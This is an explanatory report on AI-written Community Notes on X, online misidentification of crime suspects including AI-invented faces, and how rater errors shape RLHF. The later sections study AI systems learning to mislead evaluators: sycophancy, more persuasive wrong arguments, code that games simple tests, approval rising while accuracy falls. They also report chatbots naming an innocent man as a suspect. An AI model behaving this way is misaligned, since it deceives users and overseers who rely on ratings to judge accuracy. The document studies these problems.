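AI systems began submitting notes through an official interface in September 2025. By that November, eight of them wrote 5 to 10% of the notes that became public each day, according to CJR. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the publication Indicator. It described the people behind such systems as hobbyists and researchers. By June, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% on its own. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

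The AI systems only propose notes, and human raters still decide which ones the public sees. The rating scale and scoring are the same as for notes written by people, although X labels the AI notes as AI-written.

R Street Institute compared 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones. The public saw 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were rated Helpful. R Street treats the second comparison as a measure of quality, but the AI and human notes covered different posts. AI systems receive a selection of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post, including ones they consider accurate.

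*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) shows how much this selection can matter. In a field test from November 2025 to January 2026, an AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts for contributors to rate. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. This time human notes did better, with 18.0% of the 1,332 written on the same posts becoming public, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. Human writers succeeded about twice as often on these posts as they did overall in R Street's data, which suggests that much of R Street's gap came from the choice of posts.

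The comparison in the field test wasn't quite fair to the AI either. Its notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore also compared the individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The published coefficients put the difference at only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, so the finding that AI notes did better across the political spectrum depends mostly on neutral and left-leaning raters.

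AI notes' advantage was also small when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post. In 71% of these comparisons, the rater scored the two equally. In the rest, the rater scored the AI note higher 54% of the time.

Contributors can attach reasons to their ratings. On the same posts, they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22%). They also said more often that the AI note wasn't needed (37% against 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. The AI had no detectable advantage on the reason closest to accuracy, since contributors called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (in 24% and 23% of the critical ratings).

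Li and Bakker's system had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content either, and they point out that it lacked tools such as reverse image search. R Street found that AI writers marked posts as manipulated media three times as often as people did (39% against 13%), and attributed this to AI's natural advantage in detecting such media. The difference could equally come from which posts the AI writers received, or from a greater readiness to label posts synthetic. Without knowing which posts were actually manipulated, we can't tell from the two rates which writers were better at detecting it.

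### What approval of an AI-written note measures

X designed the Community Writer to produce notes that raters will approve. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note. Two language models then draft notes, one trained on what contributors previously found helpful, and further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. One of these receives 100 recent notes that raters approved and 100 that failed. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a note that looks likely to fail after as few as three ratings.

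Early deletion saves effort. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the Helpful notes but used only 22% of the ratings. But early deletion could remove an accurate note that its first few raters happened to dislike. Other parts of the process test accuracy more directly. For posts with pictures or video, one model compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources, and if a note says that footage is old, the source must contain the same footage.

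Optimising AI-written notes for raters' approval improves accuracy only as far as raters can tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 AI drafts are accurate, and that raters publish 20% of the accurate drafts and 10% of the inaccurate ones. Of the 19 published notes, 18 (95%) are accurate. If the system then learns to make its inaccurate notes as convincing as its accurate ones, raters publish 20% of both, and 18 of the 20 published notes (90%) are accurate. The publication rate has risen and accuracy has fallen, but the fall in accuracy can't be detected from the ratings.

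Nobody has shown that this is happening on X, and raters catch some obvious errors. CJR found AI notes that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in 2021 or called him a private citizen in 2025, and contributors kept them from the public. But R Street, Li and Bakker, and X's own team all judged AI notes by the ratings those notes received, and none of them had experts check a sample, as the JAMA researchers did. On 42% of the posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, only AI systems had proposed notes, so raters had no human-written note for comparison.

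## How online investigators name the wrong suspect

After a bombing or a shooting, volunteers online often try to identify the culprit, usually by judging whether two pictures show the same person. When they get it wrong, they accuse someone innocent. Anyone can post a stranger's name beside a picture of a killer, whereas a Community Note stays hidden until enough people have rated it.

Online hunts for a suspect tend to go through five steps. Someone releases an image of the suspect, volunteers propose candidates, they compare the candidates' faces with the image, a name begins to spread, and people who keep seeing the name mistake the repetition for confirmation. Each step can fail. The image may show too little of the face. The culprit may not be among the candidates, and many innocent people may look just as much like the person in the image. People drop the original doubts as they pass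 the name on, and those who hear it last can't tell whether anyone checked it.

### How many innocent people match

Suppose one person in a city of 100,000 is the culprit, and volunteers compare everyone's photograph with the police image. Suppose also that they always recognise the culprit and wrongly match one innocent person in 1,000. They will then match about 100 innocent people as well as the culprit, so about 1% of their matches will be correct.

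The likeness raises the chance that this person is the culprit about a thousandfold, but only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The volunteers see how alike the two faces are, not how low the chance was to begin with.

In practice, the volunteers look at far fewer people. If they looked at 10,000 faces at random, about ten innocent people would match, and there would be a 90% chance that the culprit was not among the faces. A match would still be right only about 1% of the time. The volunteers would then post the best match and leave out the thousands of faces they had rejected, so their audience would see a striking resemblance without knowing how long it took to find. More viewers wouldn't help much, because even if they all agreed, correctly, that the faces look alike, the match would probably still be wrong.

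A smaller pool of candidates or a second check helps far more:

| Evidence | People considered | Innocent people who match | Chance a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness alone | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Likeness, plus an unrelated check that 1 in 1,000 innocent people would pass | 100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Likeness alone, among people near the scene | 100 | 0.1 | 91% |

The last row assumes that the culprit is one of the 100. The second row holds only if the check is unrelated to the face, because someone whose nose and chin match a blurred photograph is already more likely than most people to match its mouth.

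A similarity score means little unless one knows how many other people would score as high. The conservative site Blaze News reported in *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (2025) that a computer program had found a 94% match between the officer's walk and that of the person who planted pipe bombs in Washington the day before the Capitol riot. A reader could easily mistake this for a 94% chance that she was the bomber. But if 6% of people matched as closely, a city of 100,000 would have 6,000 of them.

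A month later the FBI arrested a man instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that investigators found him through purchases of bomb-making materials, phone-tower data and a licence plate reader. Few innocent people would turn up in all three kinds of record. Blaze News retracted its story.

### The Boston Marathon search

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Volunteers on Reddit and other forums began searching photographs of the crowd. According to The Week's *The Boston manhunt*, a Reddit moderator told them to find people with black bags and post any who looked suspicious, arguing that thousands of people would do this better than a few clever investigators. Many people bring bags to a marathon, so the clue did little to narrow the search. The volunteers also had no way to confirm a suspicion,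 as New Statesman (2013) pointed out that month.

Online investigators cast suspicion on at least four innocent people, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Boston bombings* (2013). On 18 April, the *New York Post* put two men from the crowd on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". Neither was a suspect, and one was in high school. Reddit does not deserve all the blame. Poynter (2013) relayed a report that Reddit users had quickly worked out that one of the two was almost certainly not a bomber. It also noted that Reddit had a list of cleared people and was asking users not to spread their pictures.

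At about 5 p.m. that day, the FBI released grainy images of two men. Officials later said they did this partly to protect people the public was wrongly accusing. But the release also gave volunteers a new face to match, and some of them settled on Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing since 16 March. His family had posted many pictures of him online to help find him.

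Accounts differ on who first connected Tripathi to the bombing suspect. Kang (2013), in *Should Reddit Be Blamed for the Spreading of a Smear?*, a reconstruction for *The New York Times Magazine*, reports that a Reddit user posted their faces side by side within minutes of the photos' release. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, point to a former classmate who mentioned the resemblance on Twitter at 7:39 p.m., shortly before a Reddit thread discussed it. Tripathi's disappearance made him easy to think of, but there was little reason to expect a bomber to have been missing for a month.

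By 8 p.m. angry messages were appearing on the family's Facebook page. The family called their FBI contact in Providence, who said that nobody in his office believed the man in the picture was Sunil. Late that evening they closed the page, fearing that Sunil might search for his own name and find the abuse. Several people in the media noticed, and some reasoned that the family must have recognised Sunil in the picture, Kang writes. But an innocent man's family would have had just as much reason to close a page full of threats, so its disappearance was almost no evidence either way.

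At 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user announced that the Boston police scanner had named two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. But according to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), an officer had spelled out the surname Mulugeta ("M as in Mike") in connection with something else, and nobody had mentioned Tripathi. Seven minutes after the tweet, a television journalist in Hartford repeated the claim, and Twitter users shared his post more than 1,000 times within minutes. A BuzzFeed journalist then told his 81,000 followers that Reddit had been right.

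He treated the scanner report as a second source, but Tripathi's name had been circulating for hours, and whoever wrote the scanner post had probably seen it. A second report strengthens a suspicion only if it is more likely to appear when the suspicion is true, and here the rumour could easily have produced the report even if it was false. At least one journalist objected at the time that scanner reports are always unconfirmed, in a reply that The Dish (2013) preserved.

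Starbird and colleagues found that from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., one to three posts a minute linked Tripathi to the bombing, most of them speculative. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the rate jumped from 40 posts in ten minutes to 4,690. The claim supposedly from police, and the journalists who repeated it, therefore seem to have done more to spread his name than his likeness to a suspect did. A larger audience may explain part of the jump, since many people were following the police gunfight with the real suspects live that night.

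Starbird and colleagues found 22,819 posts that spread the false claim about Tripathi and 4,485 that corrected it, or about five false posts for every correction. Another rumour after the bombing, about a girl who had supposedly died while running the race, had 44 false posts for every correction. These counts are incomplete because the collection was capped at 50 posts a second and broke down at times. Corrections about Tripathi had begun to overtake the false posts before the authorities named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev at about 6:45 a.m. The crowd seems to have corrected itself, but only after several hours.

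Reporters called Tripathi's sister 58 times between 3 and 4:11 a.m., she told NPR in KPBS's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013). The search for her brother ended on 23 April, when his body was found. He had died weeks before the bombing.

Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised publicly on 22 April for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation" on the site. BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* reports that he also said the main thread about Tripathi had not been in r/findbostonbombers, the forum critics blamed most. Closing that forum earlier would therefore not have protected Tripathi.

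### Faces that a model invented

The volunteers in Boston compared Tripathi with a real photograph, but many people now ask an AI system to sharpen a suspect's photograph before they compare candidates with it.

A blurred picture of a face is compatible with many different faces. When someone asks an image model to sharpen it, the model produces one face that would fit, drawing on patterns in its training pictures. Let S be the suspect's identity, P the original photograph and G the generated picture. If the model has no other information about the suspect, then

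p(S | P, G) = p(S | P)

Someone who has already used all the information in a photograph learns nothing more about the suspect's identity from a face that a model generates from it. Brightening a dark picture can still help because it lets people see detail that the camera recorded, but a nose that the model adds and the camera never captured is only a guess.

In the city of 100,000, a wholly invented face would still match about 100 innocent people. The culprit would be no more likely to match it than anyone else, and would fail to match 999 times out of 1,000. A match would therefore identify the culprit about once in 100,000 times, no better than picking a resident at random. Actual results are less extreme because the model usually keeps the outline and any clearly visible features.

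Online investigators can also reject the right person, as some did after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025. The next day the FBI released pictures of a person of interest in a cap and sunglasses, and X users asked Grok to enhance them. Grok produced a different face, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of Tyler Robinson, the man they had arrested. Some users compared it with the generated face, listed differences in the mouth, chin and nose, and concluded that the police had the wrong man.

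The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and more than 1,000 people shared the post, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. The picture had a Grok watermark, a distorted flag on the shirt and a watch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs. The office later added a warning that the image seemed to be AI-enhanced but declined to delete the post, saying that government agencies are discouraged from doing so. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, worried that people who knew the real suspect might not call the police if he didn't resemble the generated face. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be hard to detect because an unsent tip leaves no record.

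DW's *Fact check* (2025) produced a similar picture with ChatGPT, so the problem isn't specific to Grok. Chatbots can also repeat a wrong name. After the Kirk shooting, X users accused Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto. *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025) reports that one post with more than 992,000 views attributed the claim to Fox News, and that the rumour may have started with an account impersonating a Fox station. Grok and Perplexity reportedly named him as the suspect too (AI Incident Database, *Michael Mallinson*). Someone who asked both chatbots might have taken their answers as two separate confirmations, although both may have drawn on the same false posts.

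In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in witnesses' videos, and X users asked Grok to remove it. The mask covered his lower face, so Grok had to invent most of the features people would use to recognise him. The forensics expert Hany Farid told NPR that AI enhancement tends to add facial details that may look clear but have no basis in reality.

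The generated face spread with the name Steve Grove, and angry users turned on at least two men: Steven Grove, who owned a gun shop in Missouri, and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that neither man had any link to the shooting, and that NPR and other outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

It isn't clear how much the picture contributed to the mistake. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* cites NPR for the claim that the picture helped produce the false name, but NPR says only that the two circulated together and that the origin of the name was unclear. The *Star Tribune* suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign, in which case the first people to use the name may have known it was false. Even if the agent had been called Steve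 Grove, users would still have had to work out which Steve Grove he was, and they evidently had not.

A generated face can mislead people even when police have already named the culprit. On 1 August 2026, a gunman killed two people at an Idaho restaurant and then killed himself. Police identified him as Chad Williams. An X account posted a picture that supposedly showed him with a weapon, calling it "enhanced". The picture got more than 1.4 million views on X, and the *New York Post* published it. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found distorted hands and a wavy wall in the picture. The face also didn't match a photograph that a law enforcement source had confirmed to ABC News. Tuquero traced what looked like an earlier, blurrier version to Facebook and Reddit, but police could not immediately say whether the image was authentic.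 Enhancement may have made an unverified picture look like better evidence than it was.

### A wrong name and a useful tip

After a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University on 13 December 2025, online users both accused an innocent student and helped find the killer. The accusation began two days later, when an X account posted a current student's photograph next to a police image of the suspect. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) describes how others said that the student's walk matched the suspect's, or falsely claimed that police had named him. Users with large followings then noticed that the university had removed web pages mentioning him, and they suggested a cover-up.

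The university said that it is not unusual to limit someone's online presence when strangers are publishing their personal details. As in Tripathi's case, the accusers mistook a common response to harassment for a sign of guilt. They also chose their suspect partly for his identity. He was Palestinian, openly queer and outspoken about Gaza, and Axios' *Influencers play detective* (2025) reports that prominent right-wing accounts presented this as suspicious in itself. None of this made him more likely to be the man in the video. He received death threats, and his lawyers had to answer questions from the authorities about where he had been.

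On the day the accusation began, a man known publicly only as John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that police should look for a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental. He had met the suspect several times on the day of the shooting, first in a bathroom of the engineering building and later on the street, where he saw the man unlock the car. *‘He blew this case right open’* (Kruesi, 2025) takes these details from a police affidavit. John recognised the man in the police images, but he was comparing them with someone he had seen from two feet away near the scene, so he had far fewer candidates to consider than people searching the internet for a similar face.

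The police could also check what John said. They had not mentioned a car in public, so he could not have copied the detail from their appeals. They searched their footage again and found a matching Nissan, which plate-reading cameras had recorded 14 times. The plate led to a rental company, whose records gave the name Claudio Neves Valente (Connecticut Public, *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting*, 2025). Officers found Neves Valente dead on 18 December. If John had been wrong about the car, the police would have lost some time, but he would not have exposed a named person to threats.

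The forum may have helped as well. O'Brien (2025) reports in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* that it was largely free of harmful accusations, partly because of its volunteer moderators. The chief moderator remembered the Boston case and wanted to avoid another witch hunt. Other users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said he did.

### Volunteers and the Capitol riot

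The investigation of the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 is better evidence that volunteers can identify strangers from pictures. Hundreds of people, many of them in loose groups such as the Sedition Hunters and Deep State Dogs, searched the rioters' own photographs and livestreams. By August 2021, court documents in at least 13 cases mentioned the Sedition Hunters, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI Keeps Using Clues From Volunteer Sleuths* (2021).

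The volunteers' methods took longer than comparing faces side by side, but clothing, objects and timing gave them evidence that didn't depend on the face. One volunteer kept a spreadsheet of details, such as a pink hat, so that others could recognize the same person in footage from different angles. Another used the music in the background to work out when each clip was filmed. To identify a man who had used a Taser on a police officer, members of Deep State Dogs followed the hand holding the Taser frame by frame, found the same man elsewhere in the footage with his face visible, and sent a compilation to the FBI. Some volunteers also used facial recognition software, which is riskier because it searches a very large pool for lookalikes.

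In *Sedition Hunters*, Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) collected 321,662 posts that 65,282 users made with the group's hashtag over a year. Only about 8% contained anything new, and the rest were retweets. Many of the posts showed a picture with an FBI suspect number and asked anyone who recognised the person to contact the FBI. Because people were mostly sharing requests to identify suspects, the repetition was less dangerous than in Boston, where they had shared claims about who the suspects were. However, the group also had a public "Perp sheet" on its website with pictures of suspects.

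Some of the identifications led to arrests. In February 2022 the FBI credited volunteers' information in the arrests of two men, according to Michigan Public's *2 Capitol riot suspects were arrested from online sleuths' info, documents show* (2022). In another case, described by PBS, volunteers found a rioter's name through a picture of him at work and sent his name to the FBI with evidence of what he had done. But KION notes that it isn't always clear whether volunteers contributed to an arrest or the FBI was already investigating the same person. HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt* reports that volunteers had identified hundreds more people who had not been charged. Outsiders can't easily check those names without charges.

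Nobody knows how often such volunteers are right. Yu and colleagues studied what people posted, not whether their identifications were correct, and there is no public count of the wrong names volunteers sent to the FBI. Public failures attract far more coverage than private tips that lead nowhere or searches that end without a name, and striking successes such as John's also get attention. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a list of every candidate volunteers proposed, including those they dropped, and a reliable verdict on each.

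### What differed between the cases

The correct identifications had evidence that someone could check independently of the likeness. Police compared John's description with camera footage and rental records. The Capitol volunteers matched clothes and objects across many videos, and the FBI could investigate the names they sent. The people who accused Tripathi and the Brown student relied on a resemblance, a deleted page and one another's posts.

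Sending guesses privately to the police protects innocent people, but doesn't make the guesses more accurate. If volunteers in the invented city sent all their matches to the police, officers would have to clear about 100 innocent people to find one culprit. Police do face this kind of burden. After the Capitol riot, calls and electronic tips to the FBI rose by 750%. John's tip was public before the police saw it, but he protected others by describing a car and leaving the police to find out who had driven it.

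The cases also differed in ways unrelated to safeguards. The Capitol volunteers had months to work, thousands of videos, and many suspects who had filmed themselves. The people searching for the Boston bombers had a few grainy pictures and were posting during a manhunt. Better rules might have stopped the Boston searchers from naming Tripathi, but would not have given them enough evidence to find the Tsarnaevs.

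There is less evidence that accusers are more careful when they face consequences for mistakes. Blaze News fired the reporter behind the gait story, and the former officer is suing for defamation, according to Law & Crime's *Fired 'investigative reporter' behind 'made up' Jan. 6 bombshell*. The company calls the suit meritless, and the reporter still defends his work. These consequences came only after publication, and many accusers never face any. When police named the Brown gunman, the X account that had first posted the student's picture told the student that it had never said he was the killer, only that he fitted the description.

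## How human errors enter the training and evaluation of AI systems

When someone approves a wrong answer from an AI system, the mistake can affect the system's later answers. An online investigator who names the wrong suspect can do great harm, but that mistake doesn't alter the photos investigators examine next. AI developers may use the mistaken approval to train the system, which makes it more likely to give similar answers. They also use ratings to decide whether a new version is better than the last, so the same mistake can make a worse system look like an improvement.

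### From a comparison to a reward

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second AI model that gives each response a score r, so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

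Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters should choose each of two responses half the time if their scores are equal. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Raters record only which response they chose, so the reward model has to learn from many examples what the chosen responses have in common.

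Finally, developers train the original system to produce responses with a higher r, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response y is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r(y)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller λ is, the harder the system pursues the reward.

Asking raters to compare two responses removes the error caused by general leniency, because a lenient rater is equally lenient with both. Similarly, a general tendency to say "synthetic" can't affect a side-by-side test of faces. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), shifting the ratings systematically had little effect on the resulting reward models. But a comparison doesn't remove a preference for a feature that only one of the responses has. For example, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, raters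 may prefer a longer response because it seems more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong.

### Errors that average out and errors that become the goal

Suppose careful raters would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, but a quarter of the labels are reversed at random. A then wins 65% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead shrinks, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. More comparisons make the estimate of A's win rate more precise, so the reward model can still learn that A is better.

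Experiments with artificial label noise fit this reasoning. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results still followed the trend that theory predicts, though slightly less closely. The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* scored 80% on a standard benchmark when a quarter of their training labels were random, 76% when half were, and 53%, close to chance, when all were.

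Collecting more labels does not remove a systematic preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an invented case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a certain kind of response. If two responses are equally good, the favoured kind then wins 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about one point, so the reward model can reliably learn this preference. A million more comparisons would shrink the margin of error but leave the preference in place.

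If raters prefer one response 53% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Even this small difference can have a large effect, because training multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, that factor is 3.3, and a system that used to give the two responses equally often now gives the favoured one 77% of the time.

Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the 53% harder to measure but doesn't change it. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The same formula describes how correlation limited the accuracy of crowds judging videos. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

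### Agreement with the user as an example

The best-studied bias of this kind is sycophancy, in which a system affirms what the user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when raters' preferences will produce it. They consider a prompt that contains a user's mistake, and every pair of responses in which one agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it. If the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs, are above zero, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement higher on average, and mild training will make the system agree more often.

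Because the average is over log-odds, a few agreeing responses that nearly all raters reject can outweigh many that raters mildly prefer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward favours correction.

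Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selection therefore strengthened the reward model's existing preference, whether it favoured agreement or correction.

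The test can't show how much of the problem came from people, because a reward model might also prefer a wrong answer when it can't identify the right one. An earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

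OpenAI withdrew a public update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

### What false approvals do to the approved outputs

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 70% are correct. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That is 630 correct and 90 wrong answers, so 12.5% of the approved answers are wrong. Now suppose the system learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, and raters approve 54% of them. If they still approve 630 correct answers, they now approve 162 wrong ones, and about 20.5% of the approved answers are wrong.

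| | 30% of wrong answers approved | 54% of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong answers approved | 90 | 162 |
| Share of all answers approved | 72% | 79% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 20.5% |

The approval rate has risen by seven points, although the system is no more accurate. Someone who saw only the ratings would think it had improved. The system would have to answer correctly about 81% of the time, instead of 70%, to bring the share of approved answers that are wrong back down to 12.5%.

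If we treat wrong answers as the equivalent of synthetic items, the raters' hit rate fell from 70% to 46% while their false alarm rate stayed at 10%, so their sensitivity (d') dropped from 1.8 to 1.2. The raters were as careful as before, but wrong answers had become harder to tell from right ones.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can lead models to mislead real people. They used two small language models, both now old, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which.

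In the reading task, each question came with a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

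The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built for this task and one based on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before | After | Rise in overall approval |
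|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

False approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the abstract reports as percentages. In relative terms, the increase was about 60% in both tasks. Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

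The human evaluators tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, and student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the programmers relied more on their own tests. Some of its wrong programs passed every test they wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

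### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and tried to repeat part of the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report two serious problems with the reading task. The software had cut the passages so short that the model didn't have enough text to work out the answers to about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the story.

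They then used a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had originally stayed near 50%. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy again barely exceeded chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

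The original researchers defended limiting the judges' information as realistic, since human raters often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the setup was based on earlier work in which judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction.

Chandna and colleagues found faults in all three settings, but they retrained a model in only one, the reading task with the general reward, and didn't repeat the human part of the study. Their critique therefore doesn't overturn the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular trained models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF had this effect. If a model can't find the right answer and is trained with a reward that can't identify it, the model can only become more persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault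 because about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short.

Training is most likely to produce convincing errors where the people or models giving the reward can't check the facts. How often that happens in commercial training is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed products, but through feedback from users rather than paid raters.

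*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes another training experiment in which approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got a perfect satisfaction score, a rise of 48%. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures measure changes in the text, not how many readers it would mislead.

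### Experts who apply different standards

Developers could try to avoid such errors by hiring experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint practice session, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm.

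The three raters agreed poorly on every factor. Their intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Averaging their scores would raise the overall reliability from 0.27 to about 0.53, which still counts as only fair.

The experts disagreed most on responses where a mistake could do the most harm, and least on those about ADHD. The abstract calls suicide and self-harm the most divisive category, but responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations were just as divisive, with an average deviation of 0.602 points against 0.598 for suicide.

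Most of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how well they acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Rater A's scores averaged 3.8. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

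Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20 on this factor. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one rater scoring high when others scored low. But alpha would also be negative if each of the three raters gave every response the same score, and that score differed between raters. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how strict to be rather than which responses are better. If so, asking the psychiatrists to compare pairs of responses would remove some of it, though Rater C might see no difference between the responses in most pairs.

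Neither psychiatrist is clearly wrong, so this study measures disagreement rather than error. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, a rating that neither of them thinks is right. The study also can't show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, because it had only three raters, whom the researchers chose for their different backgrounds.

### Planted errors and twelve experts

Researchers can measure human error directly by planting mistakes and counting how many of them people catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own, on ten qualities such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point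 scale, and 26 of these errors were usable.

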